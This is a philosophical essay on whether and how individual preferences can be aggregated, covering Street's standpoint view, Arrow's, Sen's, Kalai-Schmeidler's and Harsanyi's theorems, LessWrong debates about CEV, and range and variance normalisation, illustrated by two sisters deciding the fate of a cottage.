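Clippy's wish could still have some neutral value despite these cases, if that value is tiny or if there is a limit to how much such values can add up to. But a simpler explanation of why people would bend the wire is that they are kind, and their kindness responds more to hope and disappointment than to rankings of outcomes. This fits the claim about standpoint, because the reason to help comes from the helper's own values.

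Ruth could also have a reason to trade. If Clippy offers to mend the cottage roof in return for a box of paperclips, she should probably accept, but only because she wants a sound roof. Less comfortably, Clippy's values likewise give it no reason to spare Ruth unless doing so leads to more paperclips.

A further question is whether to count the preferences of Clippies that nobody has built. If merely possible preferences count, then for every possible agent with one ranking of outcomes there is another with the reverse ranking, and it is hard to see how any outcome could be better than another overall. Rabinowicz faces this problem too, and answers that a participant takes on only the preferences of actual people. He admits that favouring the actual over the merely possible is hard to justify, and suggests that this bias may be a brute fact about what people care about. So even a very inclusive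 form of preference utilitarianism seems to rely on a standpoint to settle whose preferences count.

### Subjectivism doesn't make preferences the measure of value

Lenman argues that even if the claim about standpoint is right, and nothing is good independently of what people want, it doesn't follow that we can find out what is good just by measuring what people want. He is criticizing the kind of cost-benefit analysis that treats citizens' preferences as the only thing that determines the value of an environmental policy, and he grants its defenders a broadly subjectivist view of value.

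Lenman's argument depends on the difference between *reporting* an attitude and *expressing* it. Someone who says "Snow is white" expresses a belief, but she is talking about snow. She would be talking about herself if she said "I believe that snow is white." According to expressivism, the form of subjectivism that Lenman favours, value judgements work the same way. Someone who says that cruelty is bad expresses an attitude, but she is talking about cruelty. If she were reporting her own preferences instead, disagreement would be impossible. If one man said that motherhood is good and another said that it isn't, each would be describing himself, and both could be right.

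On a very simple expressivist view, I can't coherently accept that I want something and deny that it is valuable. Nor can I coherently accept that I believe snow is white and deny that it is white. But my wanting something doesn't make it valuable, just as my believing that snow is white doesn't make it white. In Lenman's example, a man thinks it wrong to electrocute sheep because it hurts them, not because he would prefer people not to do it.

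So a subjectivist who asks what should happen to the cottage can think about the family's memories, the sisters' finances and the state of the roof. She may also care about what Ruth and Clara want, but subjectivism doesn't require her to treat their wants as the only thing that matters.

One problem for expressivism is explaining what "bad" means in a sentence like "If lying is bad, so is getting your brother to lie", where the speaker doesn't condemn anything. Street's view is different, since she holds that a person's attitudes do determine that person's reasons. But her view doesn't lead to a total either, because Ruth's reasons depend on what Ruth values, and Clara's values don't affect those reasons unless Ruth cares about Clara's values.

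### The circle

Critics often object that the claim about standpoint is circular, because if only preferences can justify preferences, nothing justifies all of them together. Street would accept this for the most basic values, as she does with the organism that values death. The circularity is a problem only if values need outside support before they can give anyone reasons, and she denies that they do.

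A more serious difficulty is that the scrutiny may not give a definite answer. Greif imagines Joe, who values both long-term health and smoking. Whichever value we start from, the other has to go. Street would start with whatever Joe values most strongly, because it is more truly his own. Greif replies that someone who starts from a weaker value may be foolish but is still valuing something, so Street's rule can't be part of what valuing *is*. It looks like an extra assumption about how people ought to reason.

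*Applications in Metaethics* (2013), a seminar handout on Street's work, finds an extra assumption even earlier. Suppose Ruth judges that Clara has conclusive reason to go to Rome, and flying is the only way to get there. From Ruth's point of view, Clara then has a reason to fly, but it doesn't follow that Clara really has one. If Ruth makes the same judgement about herself, it follows that she really has a reason to fly only if we assume that a person's own judgements can give her reasons. That assumption may be plausible, but it is already a view about what gives people reasons.

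This is a good objection to Street's hope of explaining all reasons without assuming any. It is a weaker objection to the claim about standpoint, which is mainly a denial that there is any neutral good. Someone can deny this without having a complete theory of how Joe's values fit together.

Many people try to settle conflicts like Joe's by asking what a person would want if she were fully informed and had thought everything through. This is easy for Clippy, at least if her programmers wrote her goal down, because we can keep the goal fixed and improve her knowledge. Human values are more jumbled, and the idealisation is supposed to make them coherent, so there is no finished set of values to check the result against.

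Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods and turns most of its altruistic readers into contented egoists. It is unclear whether an idealised Ruth should have read it, because she might call it brainwashing beforehand but would say afterwards that it opened her eyes. And a Ruth who knew everything might need a brain vastly larger than a human's, and might recommend projects that the actual Ruth couldn't understand.

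We could choose the method of idealisation in three ways, and each has a problem:

- We could choose it without consulting Ruth's attitudes. But then we need a standard that has authority over her whatever she values, which is the sort of thing the claim about standpoint rules out.
- We could let her present attitudes choose. But these may be the very attitudes that need correcting.
- We could let her idealised attitudes choose. But we don't know what those are until we have chosen a method.

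The second option seems most natural for someone who accepts the claim about standpoint. Ruth would then trust some ways of changing her mind and distrust others, and her idealised self would have only as much authority as she gives it.

### Caligula and the headache

Perhaps the most familiar objection to Street's view is that it accepts any consistent set of values. The philosopher Allan Gibbard describes an ideally coherent Caligula, who wants to inflict as much pain as possible and makes no mistake of fact or reasoning. Greif argues that on Street's view this Caligula has most reason to torture, so his conduct is right relative to him. Street accepts that people with radically different starting values would have radically different reasons.

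Caligula's victims still have excellent reasons to stop him, and so does everyone who cares about them. But if Street is right, the rest of us can't truthfully say that he is overlooking a reason of *his own* to stop. An expressivist might say so anyway, since on that view the claim expresses the speaker's attitudes, though Caligula could deny it just as sincerely.

Some constructivists hope to avoid this conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) attributes constructivism's appeal to its promise to explain how normative truths can be objective and binding on us. Christine Korsgaard, who follows Kant, argues that moral requirements withstand scrutiny from every agent's standpoint, whatever else the agent values. If she were right, some things would be good from every point of view, which would be nearly as useful as being good from none. But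 it is hard to find an inconsistency in Caligula's values, or in Clippy's. Each seems able to value what it values without being committed to anything about other people.

Street also has a separate argument against neutral values. Evolution has strongly influenced what people value, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if that influence had led us towards truths that hold regardless of what anyone values. But Berker (2014), in *Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?*, argues that we mostly can't draw conclusions about the ultimate grounds of normativity from facts about evolution. Someone can also reasonably reject Street's argument if they are more certain that Caligula has a reason to stop than they are of any of its premises.

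The most direct argument for neutral value comes from suffering. A terrible headache doesn't seem to be bad just because somebody judges it so. A defender of the claim about standpoint can reply that the sufferer almost always hates the pain, so it is bad from at least one standpoint. This explains why the sufferer has a reason to end it but not why anyone else does. Expressivists can add that they oppose suffering even in imaginary worlds where nobody minds it, so they can call it bad there too. That lets them say what Nagel says, but it doesn't give them the reason he wanted, one that applies even to someone who doesn't care.

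This objection casts real doubt on the claim about standpoint where suffering is concerned, but gives little reason to doubt it for preferences in general. Nagel's headache gives everyone a reason because of what it is like to have one, and the lichen on the wall has nothing comparable. If suffering is bad from no one's point of view in particular, then everyone has a reason to reduce it, which could mean refusing the sadists however many there are. It would not follow that everyone has a reason to add up preferences.

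### Who has a reason to aggregate?

If the claim about standpoint is right, no neutral reason requires a stranger to combine the sisters' preferences. It also doesn't follow that the preferences count equally, because equal weights need somebody to favour them just as unequal weights do. Someone who says that Ruth's and Clara's wishes are equally good from no one's point of view is still making a judgement from that point of view.

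Many people do have reasons to aggregate. An aunt who loves both sisters may want whatever gives them the most satisfaction in total, and Ruth may want the same if she cares about Clara as much as about herself. But such people can still disagree about what to add up. Suppose the aunt could give each sister five units of pleasure, or give Ruth nine and Clara none, and both sisters would prefer the second option. The aunt will give them five each if she cares most about pleasure, but will give Ruth the nine if she cares most about people getting what they want. On the claim about standpoint, she has no further authority to consult about which choice is really more generous.

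Other reasons to aggregate are political. Lenman thinks governments may sometimes have good grounds for consulting measures of what citizens prefer, even though these don't measure what is valuable. He compares this to majority voting. Hardly anyone believes a majority vote makes a policy right, but many people want majorities to decide certain questions, and which questions those should be is itself a political question. Someone who values living under such a procedure has a reason to accept its results, including some she dislikes. Clippy has such a reason only if the procedure leads to more paperclips than she could get without it.

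## What do the theorems on combining preferences prove?

Anyone with a reason to combine people's preferences still needs a rule for doing it. Economists have proved several theorems about which rules are possible. The answer depends mainly on whether the rule may use only the order in which each person ranks the options, or also the relative sizes of each person's own preferences, or comparisons between people as well.

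### Rankings alone

Suppose three heirs can farm a field, build on it or plant trees.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | farm | build | plant |
| Ben | build | plant | farm |
| Carl | plant | farm | build |

Anna and Carl prefer farming to building, Anna and Ben prefer building to planting, and Ben and Carl prefer planting to farming. Under majority vote, the group's preferences are circular, so whichever option it picks, two of the three heirs would prefer the same alternative.

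The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. He considered any rule that turns the rankings of a finite group into a group ranking of at least three options, and asked for four things:

- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule produces a complete ranking without circles, whatever rankings people have.
- **Pareto condition:** if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
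- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** how the group ranks two options depends only on how each person ranks those two.
- **No dictator:** there is no single person whose strict preferences the group always shares.

No rule meets all four.

Independence is the least obvious of these conditions. The Borda count, which gives two points for a first choice, one for a second and none for a third, meets the other three but fails this one. On the sisters' actual rankings, keeping, letting and selling the cottage get two points each. If Clara then decides that letting would be even worse than keeping, the totals become three for keeping, two for selling and one for letting. Keeping moves ahead of selling, although neither sister has changed her mind about which of those two she prefers. This happens because the Borda count treats the number of options between two others as a rough sign of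 how strongly someone prefers one to the other, which independence forbids.

With only two people, the proof is short:

1. Ruth prefers keeping to selling and Clara prefers selling to keeping. Suppose the rule ranks keeping at least as high as selling.
2. By independence, it must do so whenever they disagree in this way, whatever they think of letting.
3. Imagine that both sisters prefer selling to letting. By the Pareto condition the group does too, so it must also prefer keeping to letting.
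4. Ruth prefers keeping to letting in this story, but nothing in it fixes how Clara ranks those two. By independence, the group must therefore prefer keeping to letting whenever Ruth does.
5. Similar steps for the other pairs give Ruth the last word on all of them. If the rule had put selling first at step 1, Clara would have been the dictator.

For larger groups, the proof shows that any set of two or more people who can always get their way contains a smaller set who can. Repeating this step leaves one person who can always get their way.

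Arrow's theorem shows that a rule can't use rankings alone, one pair at a time, and still work well for every possible set of rankings. It is sometimes taken to show that there is no such thing as what a group wants, but that is too strong. Many actual sets of rankings cause no trouble, and many people would happily give up independence, the requirement that the group's ranking of two options depend only on how its members rank those two.

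### More information about each person

The obvious remedy is to give the rule more information. In 1970, Amartya Sen let the rule take in each person's whole utility function, but required that rescaling one person's function, while leaving everyone else's alone, make no difference to the group ranking. This requirement builds in the claim that a preference's strength is meaningful only relative to the same person's other preferences, because the group ranking can't depend on comparisons of size between people. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, concludes from Sen's result that only dictatorships remain if we keep independence and a strong Pareto condition.

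The extra information doesn't help because independence restricts the rule to two options at a time. On the claim about strength, the size of a preference shows up only in comparison with another preference of the same person, and that comparison takes at least three options. Ruth's numbers for keeping and letting are 1 and 0.7, but they could as well be 1 and 0, or 1,000 and 2, since some rescaling turns any two unequal numbers into any other two in the same order. The pair therefore shows only which option Ruth prefers, and Arrow's proof still works. Mongin proves that this remains true if we consider only utility functions that represent preferences over gambles. The rule can't use the information about risk that those functions contain.

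One might then relax independence so that the rule can use the relative sizes of each person's preferences among the available options. Ehud Kalai and David Schmeidler tested this idea in 1977 using what economists call cardinal preferences. Two utility functions represent the same cardinal preference if one is a positive affine rescaling of the other. Under Kalai and Schmeidler's version of independence, the group's preferences over a set of outcomes may depend only on people's cardinal preferences over that set. They proved that the impossibility returns if the rule must also be continuous, which means roughly that a tiny change in people's preferences can't make the group's preferences jump.

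One natural rule to test against this theorem normalises everyone's utilities, so that each person's worst outcome gets 0 and her best gets 1, and then adds them up. Qiaochu_Yuan, commenting on the LessWrong post *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (2013), worked out that this rule violates independence. To see how in the cottage example, suppose somebody mentions a fourth option, demolition. Ruth thinks demolition is worse than selling by as much as selling is worse than keeping, while Clara thinks demolition is exactly as bad as keeping.

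| | Keep | Let | Sell | Demolish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, three options | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | |
| Clara, three options | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | |
| **Total** | 1 | **1.1** | 1 | |
| Ruth, four options | 1 | 0.85 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Clara, four options | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | 1 | 1.25 | **1.5** | 0 |

Adding demolition to the options changes the winner from letting to selling, even though nobody wants demolition and neither sister has changed her mind about the other three options. Ruth is so horrified by demolition that the other three now all fall in the top half of her scale, so her preferences among them count for less.

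We could avoid this by normalising once, over every outcome that might ever come up, and keeping the scales fixed after that. Crossing an option off the list would then change nothing. But Ruth's influence over the cottage would depend on the best and worst things that could happen to her anywhere, which is also questionable.

Chichilnisky (1983), in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities and Cardinal Preferences*, proves an impossibility without requiring independence. With finitely many options, no continuous rule can both be anonymous (it doesn't matter who has which preference) and respect unanimity (if everyone has the same cardinal preference, the group has it too).

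The reason is geometrical, and is easiest to see with two people and three options. If we set aside complete indifference, each normalised preference gives one option 1, another 0 and the third something in between. By changing these numbers gradually, we can pass through all such preferences and return to the start, so they form a loop, like the hours on a clock. Suppose both sisters' preferences go once round the loop together. The group's preference must also go round once, because it matches theirs whenever they agree. But moving both together takes the group's preference round the same number of times as moving Ruth's all the way round and then Clara's. By anonymity, Ruth's turn and Clara's turn must each take it round the same whole number of times, so the total is even and cannot be one.

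Adding normalised utilities is anonymous and respects unanimity, so it must fail continuity somewhere. It fails when the sisters' preferences are exact opposites. Every option then has the same total, so the group is indifferent. If Clara changes her mind very slightly, the totals differ slightly, and rescaling them to run from 0 to 1 turns that small difference into a full-sized preference. This seems to do little harm, because a group that barely prefers one option to another is close to indifference in every way that matters. The jump appears only because the normalisation can't represent a faint preference. Qiaochu_Yuan similarly objects to how Kalai and Schmeidler defined continuity. Independence seems to be the condition in their theorem that deserves more argument.

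### Harsanyi's theorem

John Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) opens by conceding that the old idea of social welfare, as a sum of measurable and comparable utilities, had not withstood the criticism of Pareto's followers. Harsanyi then brought back the sum by a different route. He assumed that:

1. each person's preferences over gambles satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory;
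2. the group's preferences over gambles satisfy them too;
3. if everyone is indifferent between two gambles, so is the group.

The group's utility function is therefore a weighted sum of the individual ones, W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ, plus a constant that does not affect the ranking.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the proof with fruit. Ann would like an apple and Bob a strawberry, and coconuts are the worst outcome for both. Compare two ways to use a coin:

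- **Together:** on heads Ann gets an apple and Bob a strawberry, and on tails both get coconuts.
- **Apart:** on heads Ann gets an apple and Bob a coconut, and on tails Ann gets a coconut and Bob a strawberry.

Ann has a half chance of an apple either way, and Bob has a half chance of a strawberry. Each is therefore indifferent between the two gambles, and by the third assumption so is the group. Because the group also maximises expected utility, the average of its utilities must be the same for both gambles. If we give the outcome with two coconuts a group utility of 0, this means that

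W(apple, strawberry) = W(apple, coconut) + W(coconut, strawberry).

So the value of pleasing both is the value of pleasing Ann alone plus that of pleasing Bob alone. If Bob gets a coconut whatever happens, the group should rank gambles over Ann's fruit just as Ann does, so W(apple, coconut) equals Ann's utility for an apple multiplied by some constant, which is her weight. We get Bob's weight in the same way.

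Pivato, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, sets out what each version of the Pareto condition adds. If the third assumption requires only that the group be indifferent whenever everyone is, some weights may be negative. A negative weight for Clara would make the group count her liking an option against that option. If the group must also rank one gamble at least as high as another whenever everyone does, no weight is negative. If it must also prefer the first gamble whenever someone prefers it and nobody prefers the second, all the weights are positive.

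The theorem doesn't contradict Sen's, because Harsanyi never requires the group to ignore a rescaling of one person's utilities. Mongin shows that once the group ranking depends only on people's utilities, the expected-utility condition in Harsanyi's second assumption, which concerns mixing gambles with a third option, amounts to a limited kind of comparison between people. The group can then compare the size of Ruth's gain with that of Clara's loss, but it can't determine who is better off overall. Anyone who denies that such comparisons make sense therefore has a reason to reject Harsanyi's second assumption, even if it seems harmless as a principle about risk.

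### What the theorem says about the weights

For the cottage, the theorem implies that the group should add some multiple of Ruth's utilities to some multiple of Clara's. On the sisters' original scales, with both weights equal to 1, letting has the highest total. If we multiply Ruth's numbers by ten, to get 10, 7 and 0, and divide her weight by ten, she still contributes 1, 0.7 and 0, so letting still wins. We therefore can't tell from the weights alone whether the group neglects Ruth or treats the sisters equally.

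If we multiply her numbers by ten and leave her weight at 1, keeping wins. This different group ranking satisfies all of Harsanyi's assumptions just as well, and so would one that gave Ruth a million times as much weight as Clara on the original scales. Under the strongest Pareto condition, the theorem rules out a strict dictator, but it allows something very close to one.

We *can* work out the weights if we already know how the group ranks gambles. For example, if the group finds keeping and selling equally good, the sisters' weights must be equal on the original scales. But this doesn't help someone trying to find out how the group should rank things.

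Some later versions of Harsanyi's theorem seem to do better. Sen objected that Harsanyi considers only one fixed set of utility functions, so the weights could change whenever anyone changed her mind. Mongin answers this with a version in which the same weights must apply to all possible utility functions, but it brings back a form of independence. d'Aspremont and Mongin (2008), in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, keep people's preferences fixed but let their utility functions vary. They also require the group to be indifferent when two people swap utility numbers, and this anonymity condition makes all the weights equal.

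Swapping Ruth's numbers with Clara's is fair only if a given number means the same for both women, so this result does not by itself prove Bentham's utilitarianism. In this version of the theorem, rescaling Ruth's utility function alone can change the group ranking even though her preferences stay the same. Anonymity therefore determines the weights only after someone has chosen the units for each woman's utility.

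### Is it a sum of well-being?

Harsanyi took his theorem as a defence of utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being. Sen and the economist John Weymark objected that the theorem is about sums of utility, and that nothing in it connects utility to well-being. Luce and Raiffa had already called it a fallacy in 1957 to infer the strength of a person's preferences from numbers that represent her choices among gambles.

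Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate how a group that maximises the sum of utilities could fail to be utilitarian. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of her well-being. Two people could have 5 units of well-being each, or one could have 10 and the other none. The sum of well-being is 10 either way, but the sum of utilities is about 4.5 in the first case and 3.2 in the second. The group will therefore prefer the equal outcome, which makes it prioritarian, meaning that it gives extra importance to gains for people who are badly off.

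Harsanyi was unmoved, and thought that anyone who chose policies by adding up these utilities but refused to call them welfare was engaged in an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves defends him in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. Before anyone had utilities in the modern sense, people could say that one life was better for someone than another, but she argues that the meaning of "well-being" probably didn't settle when one improvement was exactly twice as large as another. Similarly, whether one box is twice the size of another depends on whether size means height or volume. If she is right, Harsanyi proposed a way to make the utilitarians' quantity precise, rather than confusing utility with a quantity they had already identified.

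This is a good reply to the charge of confusion, but it doesn't answer a second objection, which Greaves accepts and sets aside: even if utility measures well-being within each life, Harsanyi has at most established a *weighted* sum. The reply also weakens the theorem as an argument for utilitarianism, since on her account the choice of measure helps to make utilitarianism true. The most substantive result, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain, doesn't depend on what we call the numbers. Harsanyi's assumptions tie the right attitude to risk within a life to the right attitude to inequality between lives. Suppose we add that it doesn't matter who has which level of well-being. Then if it is better for Ruth to have 5 units for certain than an even chance of 10 or nothing, it is also better for two people to have 5 each than for one to have 10 and the other nothing.

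John Broome traces the weights to a different source, an ethical judgement that also makes the comparison between people. He argues that the theorem presupposes such comparisons, because it assumes that the group can rank *every* pair of options, including those that are better for Ruth and worse for Clara. In *Weighing Goods* (1991) he adds that when we judge it better to benefit Clara than Ruth, we are at the same time judging that Clara's benefit is greater, rather than first measuring the two benefits and then deciding how much each should count.

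If Broome is right, the lack of a natural unit doesn't stop us from adding up people's good, because our ethical judgements supply the unit. But his account has trouble explaining how people justify those judgements. Most of us would say that Nina's wish not to be stabbed should prevail over Peter's wish for ice cream *because* she has more at stake. If having more at stake is the same thing as counting for more, this reason explains nothing. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk side with Nebel, who denies that the theorem either presupposes or implies comparisons of well-being. On their reading, the weights convert each person's utilities into moral value, so nobody has to add Ruth's good directly to Clara's, which might be as senseless as adding a length to a mass.

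### Two arguments about CEV

Two LessWrong posts apply these results to CEV, the proposal to act on what people would want if they knew and understood more. One argues that an AI serving humanity must add up people's utilities, and the other suggests that no way of combining them is fully acceptable. The theorems behind the posts are compatible because Harsanyi's lets the group compare gains between people, which Kalai and Schmeidler's does not allow.

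*Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* assumes that every person and the AI satisfy the expected-utility axioms, that the AI prefers A to B whenever everyone does, and that there is at least one pair of options where everyone prefers the same one. These assumptions imply Harsanyi's assumption that the AI is indifferent between two options whenever everyone is. Suppose everyone is indifferent between A and B, but the AI prefers B. If we add to A a small enough chance of something everyone wants, everyone will prefer A while the AI still prefers B, which violates the second assumption.

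The post uses this to argue against people who want the AI to care about equality as well as utility. Suppose Ann and Bob each have a utility of 1 with their favourite fruit and 0 without it, and the AI adds their utilities but subtracts half the gap between them. The AI can either toss a coin to decide which of them gets their favourite fruit, or take a gamble with a 45 per cent chance that both do and a 55 per cent chance that neither does. Ann and Bob both prefer the coin toss, which gives each of them a 50 per cent chance rather than 45. The AI scores the coin toss at 0.5 and the gamble at 0.9, so it chooses the gamble against both their preferences.

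The mathematics is right, but the post goes too far in telling people who dislike the conclusion that they had "better learn to like it". Someone who cares about equality can reply that the coin is certain to leave one person with nothing, and that Ann and Bob agree on it only because neither knows who that will be. Such a person can accept the Pareto condition for outcomes and reject it for gambles. The post also claims that equality is good only because people are averse to risk, and that their utilities already reflect that aversion. This is a further ethical view that the theorem doesn't support.

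Commenters found other reasons to doubt the assumptions. If six people want one indivisible slice of pie, rolling a die seems fairest, but an agent that maximises expected utility can't prefer the roll to every one of its results. In a more worrying case, one agent wants 90 per cent of the universe turned into paperclips and another wants 90 per cent turned into staples. If they fight, each has a 30 per cent chance of winning. An AI that promises to leave neither worse off than fighting would have to prefer an even lottery between paperclips and staples to getting either for certain, which again violates the axioms. The agents could toss a coin first and then build an AI for the winner, but the AI's utility function wouldn't represent their compromise.

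Even if we accept all three assumptions, they constrain the AI's behavior very little. One commenter raised the utility monster, a creature that gets vastly more utility from resources than anyone else, and the post's author replied that we could multiply its utilities by a small number. The theorem permits this, but it also permits doing the same to the utilities of any group of humans we dislike. The argument requires a fixed population with fixed preferences, as the author later made explicit, because otherwise people could gain influence by creating supporters or killing opponents.

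*A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* starts from Arrow's theorem. It grants that the theorem may not apply, since human preferences may come in degrees, but argues that Kalai and Schmeidler's theorem does apply and may be one of the strongest objections to CEV. The post seems to confuse two kinds of continuity. It suggests that CEV could avoid Kalai and Schmeidler's theorem by modelling people without the continuity axiom of expected utility theory, but that axiom concerns how one person ranks gambles. The theorem's continuity condition concerns how the group's preferences respond to changes in its members' preferences, so dropping the axiom wouldn't remove it.

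In the comments, Yudkowsky asked what goes wrong if everyone has a utility function and we just add them up. Qiaochu_Yuan and Nisan explained that the theorem treats all rescalings of a utility function as the same preference, so it no longer applies if we fix one function for each person. This seems right to me, and it makes the objection to CEV less dramatic than the post suggests. Anyone who chooses the scales can combine wishes in a way that satisfies the other conditions, but the choice is hard to defend.

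Yudkowsky also doubted that independence is morally compelling. He imagined an auction in which everyone has the same amount to spend and can pay to prevent outcomes as well as to bring them about. If demolition is an option, Ruth may have to spend part of her money on preventing it. If it isn't, she can spend that money on keeping the cottage. An option that nobody would have chosen therefore affects the result, and it seems reasonable that it should. But equal budgets are also a choice of weights, and someone who thinks that Clara has more at stake could ask why Ruth should have as much to spend.

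## Can a common scale be built from the preferences themselves?

Most people who want to add up utilities would rather not choose the units themselves. They might instead derive the units from the pattern of each person's own preferences, for example by treating everyone's best outcome as equally good for the person who gets it. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, call this approach structuralist because it bases comparisons between people on the structure of each person's ranking. But there are several ways to do this, and they can give conflicting results even in very small cases.

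Suppose Ana and Ben have to choose one of four options together. The first two rows give their utilities, and the other rows give each option's score under three methods.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's utility | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Ben's utility | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Sum after range normalisation | **1.1** | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Sum after variance normalisation | 2.49 | **2.54** | 1.83 | 2.24 |
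| Nash product | 0.1 | 0 | **0.125** | 0 |

D is pointless, since it is no better than A for Ana and worse for Ben. Each of the other three options wins once.

### Range normalisation

Range normalisation sets each person's worst option at 0 and her best at 1, as in the demolition example:

new utility of x = (u(x) − u(worst)) / (u(best) − u(worst)).

Relative utilitarianism is the rule that adds up the results. Ana's and Ben's utilities already run from 0 to 1, so adding the figures in the table gives their range-normalised sums.

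The title of the economist Uzi Segal's article *Let's Agree That All Dictatorships Are Equally Bad* (2000) states the simplest argument for the rule. The total is 1 whether Ana gets her best option and Ben his worst or the other way round, so the rule doesn't favour one dictator over another.

Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, turn a similar thought into a proof. They start from Harsanyi's theorem, which implies that the group should maximise some weighted sum but leaves the weights open. For Ana and Ben, the rest of the argument goes roughly like this:

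1. Suppose B and D are the only options. B is best for Ben and worst for Ana, and D is the reverse.
2. If Ana and Ben traded preferences, B and D would trade places. Nothing else would change, so the group should be indifferent between them.
3. D's total is just Ana's weight and B's total is just Ben's weight, so the weights are equal.
4. Now add A and C. Each person finds each of these options exactly as good as some gamble between B and D, and Peitler and Schlag assume that adding such options doesn't change how the group ranks the others. So the weights stay equal.

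The comparison between people comes in at step 2. Someone who thinks Ben has more at stake will object that trading preferences moves his ranking to Ana but may not move the strength of his feelings. Peitler and Schlag's anonymity condition rules out this objection by letting the group consider only preferences over gambles. Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens had already given relative utilitarianism an axiomatic basis in 1999. They were looking for the weakest sufficient assumptions, and their result does not cover groups in which some people have identical or exactly opposed preferences.

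If we take D off the list, Ben's worst option becomes A, so we have to stretch his scale until A scores 0, B scores 1 and C scores 0.44. Ana's numbers stay the same. A and B now tie with a total of 1 each, although nobody would have chosen D. This happens because A, Ana's best option, has replaced D as Ben's worst. Adding demolition to the sisters' options had a similar effect on the cottage.

### Which options belong on the list?

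Peitler and Schlag think the group ranking *should* sometimes depend on context, and they try to limit how. They call an option comparable to a list if each person finds it exactly as good as some gamble over the options on that list. The gamble can differ from person to person. D isn't comparable to A, B and C because it is worse for Ben than all three, so no gamble over them is as bad for him as D. If D had been worth 0.3 to Ben, it would have been comparable, and removing it would have changed nothing.

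They also point out that Arrow makes two assumptions about context. One is independence, which they read as forbidding the group to consider preferences about options outside the menu, the list of options currently available. The other, which Arrow doesn't state as an axiom, is that taking an option off the menu never changes how the group ranks the rest. Peitler and Schlag weaken one assumption at a time, by letting only options that aren't comparable to the others make a difference. Each change leads to a form of relative utilitarianism:

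- If the menu may matter, the group should normalise over the options now available.
- If preferences about unavailable options may matter, it should normalise over everything possible in the setting. This is the rule that Dhillon and Mertens axiomatised.

Both proofs assume at least 2n + 4 possible options for n people, which means eight for Ana and Ben, though not all eight have to be available.

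Peitler and Schlag argue for considering unavailable options as well as available ones, using an example from the economist David Pearce. A planner must choose between x and y for five kindergarten children. Four of them prefer x, which gives each of them 1,001 toys instead of 1,000. The fifth has a fatal illness that y would cure, and under x this child dies a long and terrifying death. If we consider only x and y, the preferences look like an ordinary four-to-one majority. If we add four unavailable options, in each of which a different one of the first four children dies, one extra toy becomes a tiny part of what each child could gain or lose, and y scores far higher than x.

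This is a good argument against normalising over the menu. With two options, everybody who isn't indifferent has one at 0 and the other at 1, so range normalisation becomes majority voting, and x beats y by four to one. It also produces a tie between Peter's ice cream and Nina's safety. If we normalise over everything that could happen to Peter or Nina, a stabbing falls near the bottom of each person's scale, and Nina wins easily.

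But somebody then has to list the possible outcomes. If the planner forgot to include the deaths of the other four children, the planner would choose the toys again. Adding much worse outcomes would also shrink the difference between A and B for anyone who might suffer them.

Peitler and Schlag apply the wider rule to a firm that can charge students and adults different prices. When the firm charges students $20 and adults $35, consumer surplus, the amount buyers would have been willing to pay beyond what they do pay, is $10,000 for students and $61,250 for adults. If the law required a single price, the firm would charge $30, and the surplus would be $2,500 for students and $80,000 for adults. The single price gives the larger total in dollars.

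Their normalised rule, however, ranks separate prices above a single price if the two groups are the same size. It gives each person 0 for getting nothing and 1 for getting the product at cost, which is zero in this example. Switching from separate prices to a single price lowers a student's score from 0.25 to about 0.06 and raises an adult's from 0.25 to about 0.33. If fewer than about 29 per cent of the customers are students, the rule ranks the single price higher.

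Adults as a group value the free product at $245,000, and students value it at $40,000. The normalisation may be a sensible correction if adults pay more because they are richer. But if part of the difference exists because adults get more out of the product, the normalisation removes that part too.

Peitler and Schlag recommend using the menu for bargaining, because a fair share seems to depend on what the parties could achieve together. They recommend using the whole setting for public policy, because it keeps separate decisions consistent. They warn that a planner who could choose a new context for every case could justify almost anything.

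### Variance normalisation

Range normalisation uses only each person's best and worst options. In *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons* (2020), the philosophers Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord argue for equalising the variance instead, which takes all the options into account. They think this is the most plausible way to give an equal say to people who want different things, or to different moral theories when one person is unsure which is true.

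The formula is

new utility of x = (u(x) − m) / s,

where m is the person's average utility across the options and s is the standard deviation, the square root of the average squared distance from m. Subtracting m lowers every option's total by the same amount, so I have left it out of the table. The standard deviation is about 0.446 for Ana and 0.394 for Ben. Dividing by these numbers stretches Ben's scale about 1.13 times as much as Ana's. B has a higher total than A whenever Ben's scale is stretched more than 10/9, or about 1.11, times as much as hers, so B wins by a small margin.

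The difference between the methods is much larger when somebody cares about only one thing. Suppose Kim gives one of a hundred options 1 and the other ninety-nine 0, while Lee gives half of them 1 and half 0. Range normalisation treats the step from 0 to 1 as equally large for both people. The standard deviations of their scores are about 0.1 for Kim and 0.5 for Lee, so variance normalisation makes Kim's step about five times as large as Lee's.

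That seems fair if we think of influence as something each person divides among the options, since Kim has put all of hers on one. It is less convincing as a measure of how much Kim wants that option, because her only wish might be a mild one.

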